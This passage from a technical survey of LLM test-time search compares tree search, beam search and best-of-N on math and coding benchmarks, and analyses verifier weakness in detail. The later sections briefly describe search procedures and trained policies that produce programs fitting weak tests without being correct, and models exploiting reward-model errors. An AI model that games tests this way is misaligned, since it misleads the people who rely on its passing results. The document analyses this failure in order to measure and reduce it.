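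The average improvement was much smaller. Stopping on success reduced 99th-percentile latency by a factor of 1.38. Adding the second stopping rule raised that factor to 1.49, and reassigning capacity raised it to roughly 1.6. With Qwen on AMC23, reassigning capacity made latency slightly worse, because most of those problems needed only a few iterations and the extra parallel iterations mainly delayed other requests.

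On Math500, accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of serial search. On AMC23, it fell from 57.5% to 55.0% with Llama and from 72.5% to 65.0% with Qwen. Kim and colleagues attribute these changes to numerical noise. The AMC23 drops amount to only one and three answers out of 40, but a test that small can't rule out a real loss.

Jeong and colleagues consider Monte Carlo tree search less practical than beam search when users are waiting. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, beam search's 99th-percentile latency was 1.64 times that of even serial tree search. Their beam search generated more tokens per problem, which delays other requests on a busy server. Latency depends mostly on the number of tokens generated in sequence when the hardware is idle, but the total number matters more when requests are queuing.

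### When a fixed token budget runs low

Many applications allow a fixed number of tokens per problem. An ordinary tree search behaves the same way from the first token to the last, so it may open new branches when it no longer has enough tokens to finish them. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, developed a search called BG-MCTS that explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing solutions towards the end. It tracks the share of the budget that remains,

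ρ = 1 − (tokens used) / (token budget),

and uses ρ in three ways:

- It multiplies the exploration bonus by ρ, so the bonus shrinks to nothing as the tokens run out.
- It adds (1 − ρ) · d / D to the value of an unfinished node, where d is the node's depth and D is the typical depth of a finished solution. For a node halfway to a finished solution, this adds 0.05 when 90% of the budget remains and 0.45 when 10% remains.
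- It scores the option of adding another child to a node as μ + ρσ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the existing children's scores. Disagreement among the children encourages a new attempt early in the search but hardly matters at the end.

The table shows accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels in Math500, averaged over three runs. Each method returned the answer with the highest reward.

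| Model | Token budget | Repeated sampling | Ordinary tree search | BG-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 39.3% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30,000 | 45.0% | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 63.2% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20,000 | 66.4% | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30,000 | 70.2% | 65.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10,000 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
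| Qwen3-32B | 20,000 | 76.1% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30,000 | 76.6% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

BG-MCTS beat ordinary tree search in every row, by 1.3 to 8.0 points. Its lead over repeated sampling was smaller, and with Llama, BG-MCTS was level with repeated sampling at 10,000 tokens and slightly behind at 30,000. Ordinary tree search did worse than repeated sampling in seven of the nine rows, so whether a tree helps can depend on how the search uses a small budget.

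It is less clear that all three changes are needed. Removing the depth bonus raised Llama's average accuracy from 43.4% to 44.8% but lowered Qwen2.5's from 69.1% to 68.0%. The budget also counts only the policy model's tokens, so it excludes the computation used by the scorer, GenPRM-7B, which generates reasoning text before giving a score.

Stopping early is a poor strategy if the saved tokens can't be used elsewhere. LiteSearch, which stops once it is confident, averaged at most 28.1% with Llama on these problems, compared with 39.0% for ordinary tree search. But on a shared server, the saved tokens can go to other requests.

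Agents that use tools may run out of tool calls before they run out of tokens. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) therefore sets r to the smaller of the shares of tool calls and tokens remaining, and chooses nodes with probability roughly proportional to their value raised to the power 1/r. If two nodes have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the better one is twice as likely to be chosen as the other at the start, and 16 times as likely when a quarter of the scarcer resource remains.

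### Matching the method to the difficulty

The best-known study of how to divide a budget is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It tested a PaLM 2 model on 500 MATH problems, sorted into five equal groups by the model's single-sample accuracy. It compared best-of-N, using a reward-weighted vote, with beam search guided by a process reward model.

Beam search did better than best-of-N with small budgets and on fairly hard problems, but worse on easy problems and with large budgets, where it tended to exploit errors in the reward model. Neither method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems. In a separate experiment with a model trained to revise its own answers, using the whole budget for one chain of revisions worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts.

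With 16 solutions per problem, choosing the best search method for each difficulty group nearly matched best-of-N with 64. But Snell and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 samples, 128 times the budget of 16, and did not count the computation this took. The result therefore shows how much computation a system could save if each problem's difficulty were already known.

They also tested lookahead search, which continues each step a little further before scoring it. They regarded it as representative of Monte Carlo tree search, and it generally performed worst at the same budget. But lookahead search has no exploration bonus and never returns to a branch it has dropped, so its performance is weak evidence about searches that use PUCT.

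*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models. Below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was again better on easy problems and beam search was better on harder ones. Models from 7 to 32 billion parameters did well with several separate beam searches on easy and medium problems, but still did best with a single beam search on hard ones. At 72 billion parameters, best-of-N was best at every level of difficulty.

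Liu and colleagues also replaced the five equal groups with fixed accuracy limits. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76% of Math500 problems more than 80% of the time, so with equal groups, many problems that are easy for this model would be labeled fairly hard. Search sometimes did worse than a majority vote when the reward model was trained on other models' solutions.

Agarwal and colleagues found that no single strategy was best across eight newer models, most of them trained to reason at length. Wider beams didn't help any of the models and made several less accurate. This beam search chose text by its probability instead of using a reward model, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier findings on guided search.

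More recent attempts to adjust the budget without knowing the difficulty in advance have had mixed results. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives more of the samples to questions on which the model seems uncertain. Across five models, this beat giving every question the same number, mainly when the average was about four to eight samples per question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) used signals from a first answer to choose one of three strategies. With Qwen3-8B, the adaptive choice scored 85.6%, compared with 85.8% for always writing a single chain of reasoning and 86.7% for always revising. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) points out that research in this area rarely examines which workloads benefit from moving computation between problems.

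### The order of decisions

Someone setting a budget for a new task can avoid most of the expense by running the cheap tests first.

1. **Measure single-sample accuracy and coverage.** Draw perhaps 32 solutions to each of a hundred problems with known answers. If coverage is barely above single-sample accuracy, a better way of choosing among these solutions can't help much. If both are close to zero, a stronger model is probably a better use of the money. Snell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their hardest problems.

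2. **Test the verifier on the same solutions.** Work out what share of the available gain it captures. For a tree search, also cut some solutions short, finish each one several times, and check whether the beginnings with higher scores succeed more often. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) cites evidence that tree search can be 10 to 20 times slower than repeated revision, especially if the scorer tells good from bad less than 90% of the time.

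3. **Try best-of-N.** The stored solutions are enough to estimate its accuracy for 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates without generating anything new. Include a majority vote and a reward-weighted vote, and stop increasing N when the curve flattens.

4. **Decide whether to build a tree.** A tree is worth trying if complete solutions are rarely correct, the verifier can recognise a good beginning, and users can wait. Give it the same total computation as best-of-N, including the scorer's share, and record the slowest responses as well as the average. Wei and colleagues advise against search for short or easy problems, and when checking the solutions would take up most of the budget.

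## Measured gains on reasoning problems

Tree search usually beats a single answer, but so do methods that use less compute. A fair test therefore compares tree search with one sample, a majority vote over independent samples, and best-of-N with the same verifier and similar compute. Most papers leave out at least one of these baselines.

### Equal-token tests with Llama 2

Feng and colleagues included all three in 2023, although their models are very weak by current standards. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three reasoning tasks, and the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 small for chess endgames and chat replies. For each task, they counted every token the search generated, including those in abandoned branches, and let independent sampling generate roughly as many.

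The table shows MCTS-α, the variant that commits to one step at a time. "One answer" is generated by always taking the most likely token. The best-of-N column uses a reward-weighted vote for the three reasoning tasks and the highest-scoring sample for the other two. The last two columns count tokens per problem, except for chat replies, where they count runs of the model.

| Task | One answer | Majority vote | Best-of-N | MCTS-α | Cost of best-of-N | Cost of MCTS-α |
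|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% | 46.8% | 52.3% | 51.9% | 500 | 561 |
| Game24 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 50.6% | 63.3% | 684 | 412 |
| PrOntoQA | 48.8% | 61.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% | 273 | 190 |
| Chess endgames (win rate) | 58.1% | – | 73.8% | 96.9% | 782 | 797 |
| Chat replies (reward) | 0.32 | – | 1.52 | 2.22 | 580 | 186 |

On GSM8K, tree search scored 10.5 points higher than a single answer, but weighted voting did slightly better than tree search with fewer tokens. On Game24, tree search beat weighted voting by 12.7 points and used 40% fewer tokens.

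A shortage of correct candidates probably explains much of this difference. At 76 tokens per solution, 684 tokens are enough for nine attempts at a Game24 puzzle. If each attempt is right 12.7% of the time on average, coverage can't exceed about 71%, and it will be lower if some puzzles are harder than others. On GSM8K, 500 tokens are enough for five solutions, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of 93%. The weighted vote scored far below that ceiling, so its main problem was choosing the right answer, and a tree guided by similar scores has the same problem. On Game24, the tree could improve the candidates themselves. MCTS-Rollout, the variant that restarts from the original problem, solved 71.3% of the puzzles with 670 tokens, about as many as perfect selection from nine independent attempts could have solved.

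Game24 also suits early scoring. After one operation, only three numbers are left. A trained value model can learn which sets of three can still make 24, so the search can drop a bad first operation. The first sentence of a word problem's solution is often a much weaker guide to how the solution will end.

Feng and colleagues explain the GSM8K result differently. Independent sampling can produce any sentence, while their tree allowed only six sampled sentences at each node. This can't be the whole explanation, because raising the limit to ten on GSM8K hardly helped.

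Following the highest-valued step at each level did about as well as MCTS-α on GSM8K and Game24, so most of the benefit on those tasks came from scoring steps early. In deeper trees, the same method won only 67.8% of chess endgames, and its chat replies scored −1.30, compared with 0.32 without search.

### rStar-Math: code-checked steps and a preference model

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known large gain. Its system raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 58.8% to 90.0% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, matching o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length. The gain is the combined effect of a retrained policy model, a new step scorer and tree search.

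Each step in an rStar-Math tree is a piece of Python code with its explanation written as a comment. The software runs the new code together with the code from all earlier steps and drops the step if the program fails. This removes broken calculations, but wrong code can still run. One of the paper's examples is a proof that uses Fermat's little theorem. Its argument is almost entirely in the comments and the last line just prints the conclusion, so running the program doesn't test whether the proof is valid.

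The search runs on problems with known answers to produce training data. A complete solution scores 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each step's value is the average score of the solutions that pass through it. A step that leads to three right answers and one wrong one has value (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

Guan and colleagues consider these values too noisy to serve as exact targets, since even a careful human would struggle to say which of several correct steps deserves 0.7 and which deserves 0.8. But the values do separate good steps from bad ones. The team therefore trained a *process preference model* on pairs of steps. At each point in a solution, they took the two highest-valued steps that led to right answers and the two lowest-valued steps that led to wrong ones, all following the same earlier text. (For the final step they compared whole solutions, because identical reasoning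 rarely ends in different answers.) For a good step with score r⁺ and a bad one with score r⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x),

averaged over the four possible pairs. If the good step scores 0.6 and the bad one −0.2, the loss is 0.37. Doubling the gap to 1.6 halves it to 0.18. Only the difference matters, so the model learns to rank alternatives, which is what a search needs when choosing a branch.

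The preference model had a modest advantage over a scorer trained in the ordinary way, directly on the step values. With the same final policy model and the same kind of search, the preference model reached 89.4% on MATH and 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 88.2% and 46.7% for the other scorer. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from a US competition for strong high-school students, so the difference there is a single problem.

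The training ran in four rounds on 747,000 problems:

1. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, searched for solutions, and the best of them trained the first 7-billion-parameter policy model.
2. That small model ran 16 search iterations per problem, enough to train the first reliable preference model.
3. The preference model guided the next search, which produced better solutions and solved more of the hard problems.
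4. Problems that remained unsolved after 16 iterations got another 64, and then up to 128.

The share of training problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% in the first round to 90% in the last. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the unsolved problems by hand and found that 19 had wrong reference answers, so they ran no more rounds. The first round took about two weeks on 80 H100 processors. The next two rounds took three days each on 60 A100s, and the last took a week.

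### Separating retraining from search

Guan and colleagues also tested each round's policy model without search, so the gains from training and from search can be separated. The search columns below use eight solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on AIME.

| Policy model | MATH, one answer | MATH, search | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before retraining | 58.8% | – | 0.0% | – |
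| Round 1 | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Round 2 | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| Round 3 | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Round 4 | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

On MATH, retraining raised single-answer accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, and search added another 11.0. On AIME, retraining added 26.7 points and search added another 23.3.

How the gain divides between better training and better search depends on which comes first, because the two partly correct the same mistakes. With the round-1 policy model and the final preference model, search reached 87.0% on MATH, 17.4 points above that policy's single answer. Replacing the policy with the round-4 version then added only 2.4 points.

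Some of the retraining gain also came from tree search, which generated the training data. Fine-tuning the same starting model on randomly sampled correct solutions gave 72.4% on MATH, and choosing the samples with an outcome reward model gave 73.4%. Fine-tuning on solutions from the tree gave 78.4%, five points higher than the better alternative.

Feng and colleagues tried one round of retraining on GSM8K. Retraining the policy model on solutions from the tree search raised its single-answer accuracy from 41.4% to 47.9%, but fine-tuning on correct independent samples reached 47.5% without tree search. Retraining both the policy model and the scorers raised the accuracy of MCTS-α from 51.9% to 56.5%.

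The rStar-Math gain starts from the 58.8% scored by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, so it looks larger than it would to someone choosing between available systems. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 82.6% on MATH with one answer, more than Guan and colleagues' retrained policy. With best-of-8 and a 72-billion-parameter reward model, it scores 88.4%, one point below rStar-Math with the same number of solutions. On GSM8K, best-of-8 scored 97.9% and rStar-Math 95.0%. On AIME, rStar-Math solved 15 problems (50.0%), while best-of-16 solved eight (26.7%).

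These comparisons change the policy model and the scorer along with the search, so they can't show how much the tree contributed. Guan and colleagues ran best-of-N with their final policy, which gave 82.6% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME, but they scored it with an outcome model. They don't report best-of-N with the preference model, which is the comparison needed to measure the tree's contribution, or a majority vote.

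The amounts of computation were also unequal. The search sampled 32 candidates for every step, and each MATH solution took 5,453 generated tokens on average. Eight solutions therefore took about 44,000 tokens per problem, and 16 solutions to an AIME problem took about 250,000. If an ordinary MATH solution is 500 tokens long, then by the formula in the previous section, best-of-8 uses about half as many operations as rStar-Math, even with a scorer ten times as large. Increasing the number of solutions to 64 raised MATH accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.0% and solved one more AIME problem.

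The scorer seems to have mattered more than the size of the policy model. Guan and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the round-4 solutions. With a single answer, these models scored 68.0% and 74.8% on MATH, compared with 78.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When the same preference model guided the search, the three scored 85.4%, 87.8% and 89.4%, so the spread shrank from about ten points to four.

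### The same model and scorer on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the tree by keeping the policy model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct) and its process reward model fixed and changing only the search. They tested each method on 23 problem sets ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2025. Their Monte Carlo tree search samples eight next steps at each expansion, completes the solution with a rollout, scores the finished text and passes the average score back up the tree.

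| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step, no going back | 71.6% | 56 |
| Beam search with 4 beams, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |
| Coverage of the 8 solutions | 79.8% | 82 |

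Tree search generated about 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8 and scored 1.5 points lower. Best-of-8 scored only 1.3 points above the majority vote, although a perfect scorer choosing from the same solutions could have added another seven points. The comparison has no single-sample baseline.

Tree search's whole deficit comes from one problem set, MMLU-STEM, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. Tree search scored 31.7% on it, while best-of-8 scored 74.0% and the beam searches about the same. A drop this large on a single set looks more like a fault in that run, perhaps in reading the answers, than a weakness of tree search, but the paper doesn't explain it. Over the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%. Across all 23, tree search scored higher than best-of-8 on 10, lower on 11 and the same on 2.

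Cinquin and colleagues found no significant difference between tree search and best-of-8 (p = 0.987) using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and so limits the influence of one extreme result. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a real one. For the 22 sets without MMLU-STEM, the published accuracies give a 95% interval for the average difference of roughly two points in favour of best-of-8 to three points in favour of tree search. Showing that the methods are equivalent would require the whole interval to lie within a margin too small to matter, such as one point either way, and this interval is too wide.

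A mean over problem sets could also hide a benefit on the hardest sets. Tree search beat best-of-8 by ten percentage points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 30 on each. On OlympiadBench, another hard set, tree search scored half a point lower than best-of-8.

#### Why early scores helped so little

Cinquin and colleagues tested how well the scorer judged unfinished solutions by measuring the correlation between a step's score and whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounted for about 25% of the variation in correctness near the end and 14% ten steps earlier.

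Some of this fall in correlation is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate made after the first step can't predict the policy model's later mistakes. But the results of the different searches also suggest that the scorer was poor at comparing unfinished solutions. Best-first search relies on such comparisons more than any other method in the table, and only about half of its searches reached a final answer. Monte Carlo tree search uses only the scores of finished solutions, and it had the best average rank of the tree methods.

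More candidates at each step didn't help. Raising the number from six to 20 in the search that never goes back more than tripled the tokens and lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a rule that decides when to stop sampling. If m is the best score so far, f is the score of the next candidate and c is the cost of sampling it, the search continues as long as

E[ max(0, f − m) ] > c.

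The left side is the expected improvement, which the method estimates from the scores already seen. The method is a sensible way to find the highest-scoring step, but it reached only 70.5% with a fixed cost and 71.4% with a cost that rose during the search. Finding higher-scoring steps helps little if the score poorly predicts which steps lead to a correct answer.

The scorer was also less reliable on datasets it wasn't trained on. Its scores correlated better with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of its training data, than on the other 21 datasets.

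These results come from one policy model and one reward model. Cinquin and colleagues expect the same result with other process reward models that have similar faults. A better reward model could change the result, and so could a weaker policy model, which would leave more correct solutions for a search to find.

### Papers that put tree search ahead

Kim and colleagues' 2026 paper tests tree search only against beam search, though it states that tree search with a verifier consistently beats best-of-N. On Math500, serial tree search scored 75.3% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 88.3% with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, while beam search scored 72.9% and 87.1%. On the 40 problems of AMC23, tree search solved two more than beam search with each model. Tree search also generated fewer tokens, so the results are good evidence that it outperforms beam search with a width of eight. They don't show whether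 either method is better than generating independent solutions with the same number of tokens.

PRISM-MCTS (Cheng et al., 2026) adds a memory shared by all branches of the search tree. The system stores steps that score above one threshold as examples to follow and steps that score below another as mistakes to avoid. A language model condenses these records, and the policy model receives them as input when it writes later steps in any branch. This can prevent the policy model from repeating a mistake it made in another branch.

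The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500, on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. ReST-MCTS* and MCTS-RAG are earlier tree-search methods, and MCTS-RAG can also look up documents.

| Model | Method | MATH-500, hardest level | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | One answer | 79.3% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | ReST-MCTS* | 70.9% | 20.0% | 60.6% |
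| GPT-4.1-mini | MCTS-RAG | 80.6% | 50.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PRISM-MCTS | 82.1% | 53.3% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One answer | 75.1% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ReST-MCTS* | 77.6% | 20.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MCTS-RAG | 94.0% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | PRISM-MCTS | 93.3% | 63.3% | 65.2% |

The gains over a single answer range from about three to 19 points. But the comparison doesn't include majority voting or best-of-N, so independent samples might have produced some or all of the gains. The methods compared also didn't use equal computation. Cheng and colleagues measured efficiency by the number of reasoning paths. On GPQA with GPT-4.1-mini, this fell from 18.8 with MCTS-RAG to 8.4 with their method. That count leaves out the tokens spent on scoring steps, condensing notes and reading them again in later prompts.

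Two other details make the results harder to interpret. On a fact-checking benchmark, the headline result for GPT-4.1-mini matches a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored the steps and managed the memory. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters did almost as well in that role, although its searches explored more paths. The three tree searches also had very different results. ReST-MCTS* solved 20% of the AIME problems with either model, less than half the share solved with a single sampled answer.

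The memory seems to help. Removing it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on the MATH problems from about 82% to 77%, which is below the model's score when it gives a single answer.

The best recent evidence for tree search comes from the fixed-budget experiments by Miyamoto and colleagues in the previous section. Averaged over three models and three budgets, their budget-aware search, BG-MCTS, scored 2.2 points above best-of-N, while ordinary tree search scored 2.2 points below it.

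### Models trained to reason at length

Since late 2024, the strongest models have done much of this work inside a single answer, writing long chains of reasoning in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning produced this behaviour in an open-weight model. For mathematics, the training rewarded correct final answers without using a process reward model or a search tree.

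With one sample, DeepSeek-R1 solved 97.3% of MATH-500 and 79.8% of AIME 2024. rStar-Math, released in the same month, needed 64 searched solutions to reach 90.0% and 53.3%. DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison for DeepSeek-R1 because it has the same base but wasn't trained to reason at length. According to the rStar-Math paper, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2% on MATH and 39.2% on AIME 2024, so learning to reason at length roughly doubled the AIME score.

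The DeepSeek team first tried step rewards and tree search, but dropped both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, summarises the team's reasons.

Process rewards had three problems. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A policy model in training also learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model in response complicates the whole process.

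Tree search failed for two reasons. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the team capped the number of extensions at each node, and the search then got stuck in local optima. The value model guiding the search was also hard to train, and without a good one, the policy model couldn't keep improving by learning from its own searches.

Guo and colleagues explain the second difficulty in more general terms. A value model has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is inherently hard when the only feedback comes at the end. Their training method avoids the need for one by sampling a group of answers to each question and comparing them with each other. An answer with reward r gets credit

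A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

This negative report is about using tree search to train a model, so it doesn't show that search fails at inference with a fixed scorer. rStar-Math succeeded at repeated training through search, but under easier conditions: every problem was mathematical, every step came with code, and a much larger model supplied the first solutions. *DeepSearch* (2025) also uses tree search during reinforcement learning of reasoning models. It treats every 256 tokens as one step, so a 16,384-token answer is at most 64 levels deep. In tests with steps of 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer steps made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution.

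The difference between a step's correctness and its value matters more in a long chain of reasoning than in a short solution. A model that often corrects itself may recover 20 lines after a wrong step, but a search guided by a process reward model would already have dropped that branch.

Treating a complete answer as one node avoids this problem. Sakana AI's tests with the reasoning model o4-mini, described earlier, did this, and adaptive tree search had somewhat higher coverage than repeated sampling. Searching inside the reasoning did worse in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues. Wider beams helped none of the models, although no reward model guided the search.

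Another advantage of long reasoning over majority voting and tree search, according to Guo and colleagues, is that the model writes more on hard problems and less on easy ones without a separate rule. It still sometimes writes far too much on easy questions. A tree search with a good stopping rule can also save tokens on easy problems, which narrows the difference.

Many of the benchmarks in this section now leave strong models little room to improve. By January 2025, GSM8K scores had reached about 98% with best-of-8, and DeepSeek-R1 had scored 97.3% on MATH-500, leaving fewer than 3 points for search to add. Strong models have since saturated AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond as well. The large gains on these benchmarks come mostly from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and they are a poor guide to how much tree search would improve a current frontier model.

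### Gains over one sample and over best-of-N

The table gives differences in percentage points. A dash means the paper has no such baseline. For rStar-Math, the single sample comes from the retrained policy model, so the gain excludes any improvement from retraining. The rows for Miyamoto and colleagues average over nine combinations of model and budget.

| Work and task | Tree search | Gain over one sample | Gain over majority vote | Gain over best-of-N | Similar cost to best-of-N? |
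|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, GSM8K | MCTS-α | +10.5 | +5.1 | −0.4 | yes |
| Feng and colleagues, Game24 | MCTS-α | +50.6 | +48.7 | +12.7 | yes, tree used less |
| Feng and colleagues, PrOntoQA | MCTS-α | +50.6 | +38.3 | +16.2 | yes, tree used less |
| Guan and colleagues, MATH | rStar-Math | +11.0 | – | +6.8, with a different scorer | no, matched by number of solutions |
| Guan and colleagues, AIME 2024 | rStar-Math | +23.3 | – | +23.3, with a different scorer | no, matched by number of solutions |
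| Cinquin and colleagues, 23 sets | Monte Carlo tree search | – | −0.2 | −1.5 | no, tree used 11 times the tokens |
| Cheng and colleagues, hardest MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini | PRISM-MCTS | +2.8 | – | – | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, hardest MATH-500, Qwen3-30B-A3B | PRISM-MCTS | +18.2 | – | – | – |
| Miyamoto and colleagues, hardest Math500 | ordinary tree search | – | – | −2.2 | yes |
| Miyamoto and colleagues, hardest Math500 | BG-MCTS | – | – | +2.2 | yes |

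## How the search goes wrong and how to notice

A larger search budget can leave accuracy unchanged or even lower it. More computation alone doesn't stop the verifier from accepting a wrong solution, which the system may then return even though it has a correct candidate. Nor does it stop the search from dropping correct candidates before finishing them.

### Wrong solutions that pass

Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, t the share of correct candidates that pass the verifier, and f the share of wrong candidates that pass. Out of all candidates, a share p·t are correct and pass, while a share (1 − p)·f are wrong and pass. The accuracy among passing candidates is therefore

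p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose the tests pass every correct program (t = 1) and one in ten wrong programs (f = 0.1). If 30% of 1,000 candidates are correct (p = 0.3), then 300 correct programs and 70 wrong ones pass, so a passing program picked at random is correct 81% of the time. If only 5% are correct (p = 0.05), then 50 correct programs and 95 wrong ones pass, and accuracy falls to 34%.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but it doesn't change these percentages. At p = 0.05, coverage is 40% with 10 samples and 99% with 100, but a system that returns the first passing program is right 27% of the time with 10 samples and 34% with 100, which is its limit however many samples it draws. Reaching 90% would require an f of about 5% at p = 0.3 and about 0.6% at p = 0.05, so hard problems need much stricter tests.

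Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked the passing programs with the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program that converted every number to an integer passed because the original tests contained only integers.

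Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited sampling, several models would be less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. But the formula gives the same pattern even if f is equal for all models, because weaker models have a lower p.

The share of returned programs that are wrong also grows with the number of attempts. The search solves easy problems within a few tries, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where each attempt is unlikely to be correct. A program that passes after 80 failures is less likely to be correct than one that passes on the second try.

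This matters most when a wrong program does real damage. If a correct program has value 1 and a wrong one has value −c, returning a passing program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 4 that is 80%, which the p = 0.3 example barely meets. In the experiments with c = 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even when computation was not penalized. For larger c, the best number was sometimes zero.

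#### How weak real test suites are

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measures f directly. On average, 8.27% of incorrect solutions passed all the original tests, and adding generated tests cut this to 2.11%. With p = 0.05 and t = 1, the formula gives an accuracy of 39% with the original tests and 71% with the added ones. But on 134 of the 257 problems with generated tests, the new tests also rejected some solutions known to be correct, so t fell too.

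Most other studies report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which depends on p as well as f. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-examined 11,041 repairs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write plausible but wrong repairs that passed every existing test, then added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the original repairs, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, the repair had to convert a database password to a string, but the original test only used a password that was already a string, so 25 repairs without the conversion had passed.

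Earlier efforts caught far fewer mistakes. *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 wrong repairs on the same benchmark, though it checked an older leaderboard. A low count may therefore only mean that the checking was not thorough enough.

Contest problems tend to have better tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had coding agents write difficult tests for problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, given the problem statement and one reference solution. They found that at least 906 of 20,375 human submissions accepted by AtCoder (4.4%) were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found errors in 4 of 216 passing repairs that differed from the reference solution, and cites an error rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 code completions.

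Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, among audited problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected working solutions. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that about 10% of solutions on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The task description often didn't specify what the hidden tests required, so some of the failing programs were reasonable readings of the task.

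A tree search could make f worse than these figures suggest, because it revises failing programs until they pass, and some revisions may fit the tests without fixing the underlying mistake. When this happens, the share of problems with a passing program grows while accuracy on hidden tests stays flat. The best remedy is to add tests that distinguish between the surviving programs, as AdverMCTS does, and to check the new tests against known correct solutions. A stronger policy model also helps, because it raises p.

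#### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean has an f close to zero, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. With f = 0, the formula gives 100% for any p above zero, and extra samples can only help. If the checker rejects some valid proofs, for instance because it runs out of time, the search can try again.

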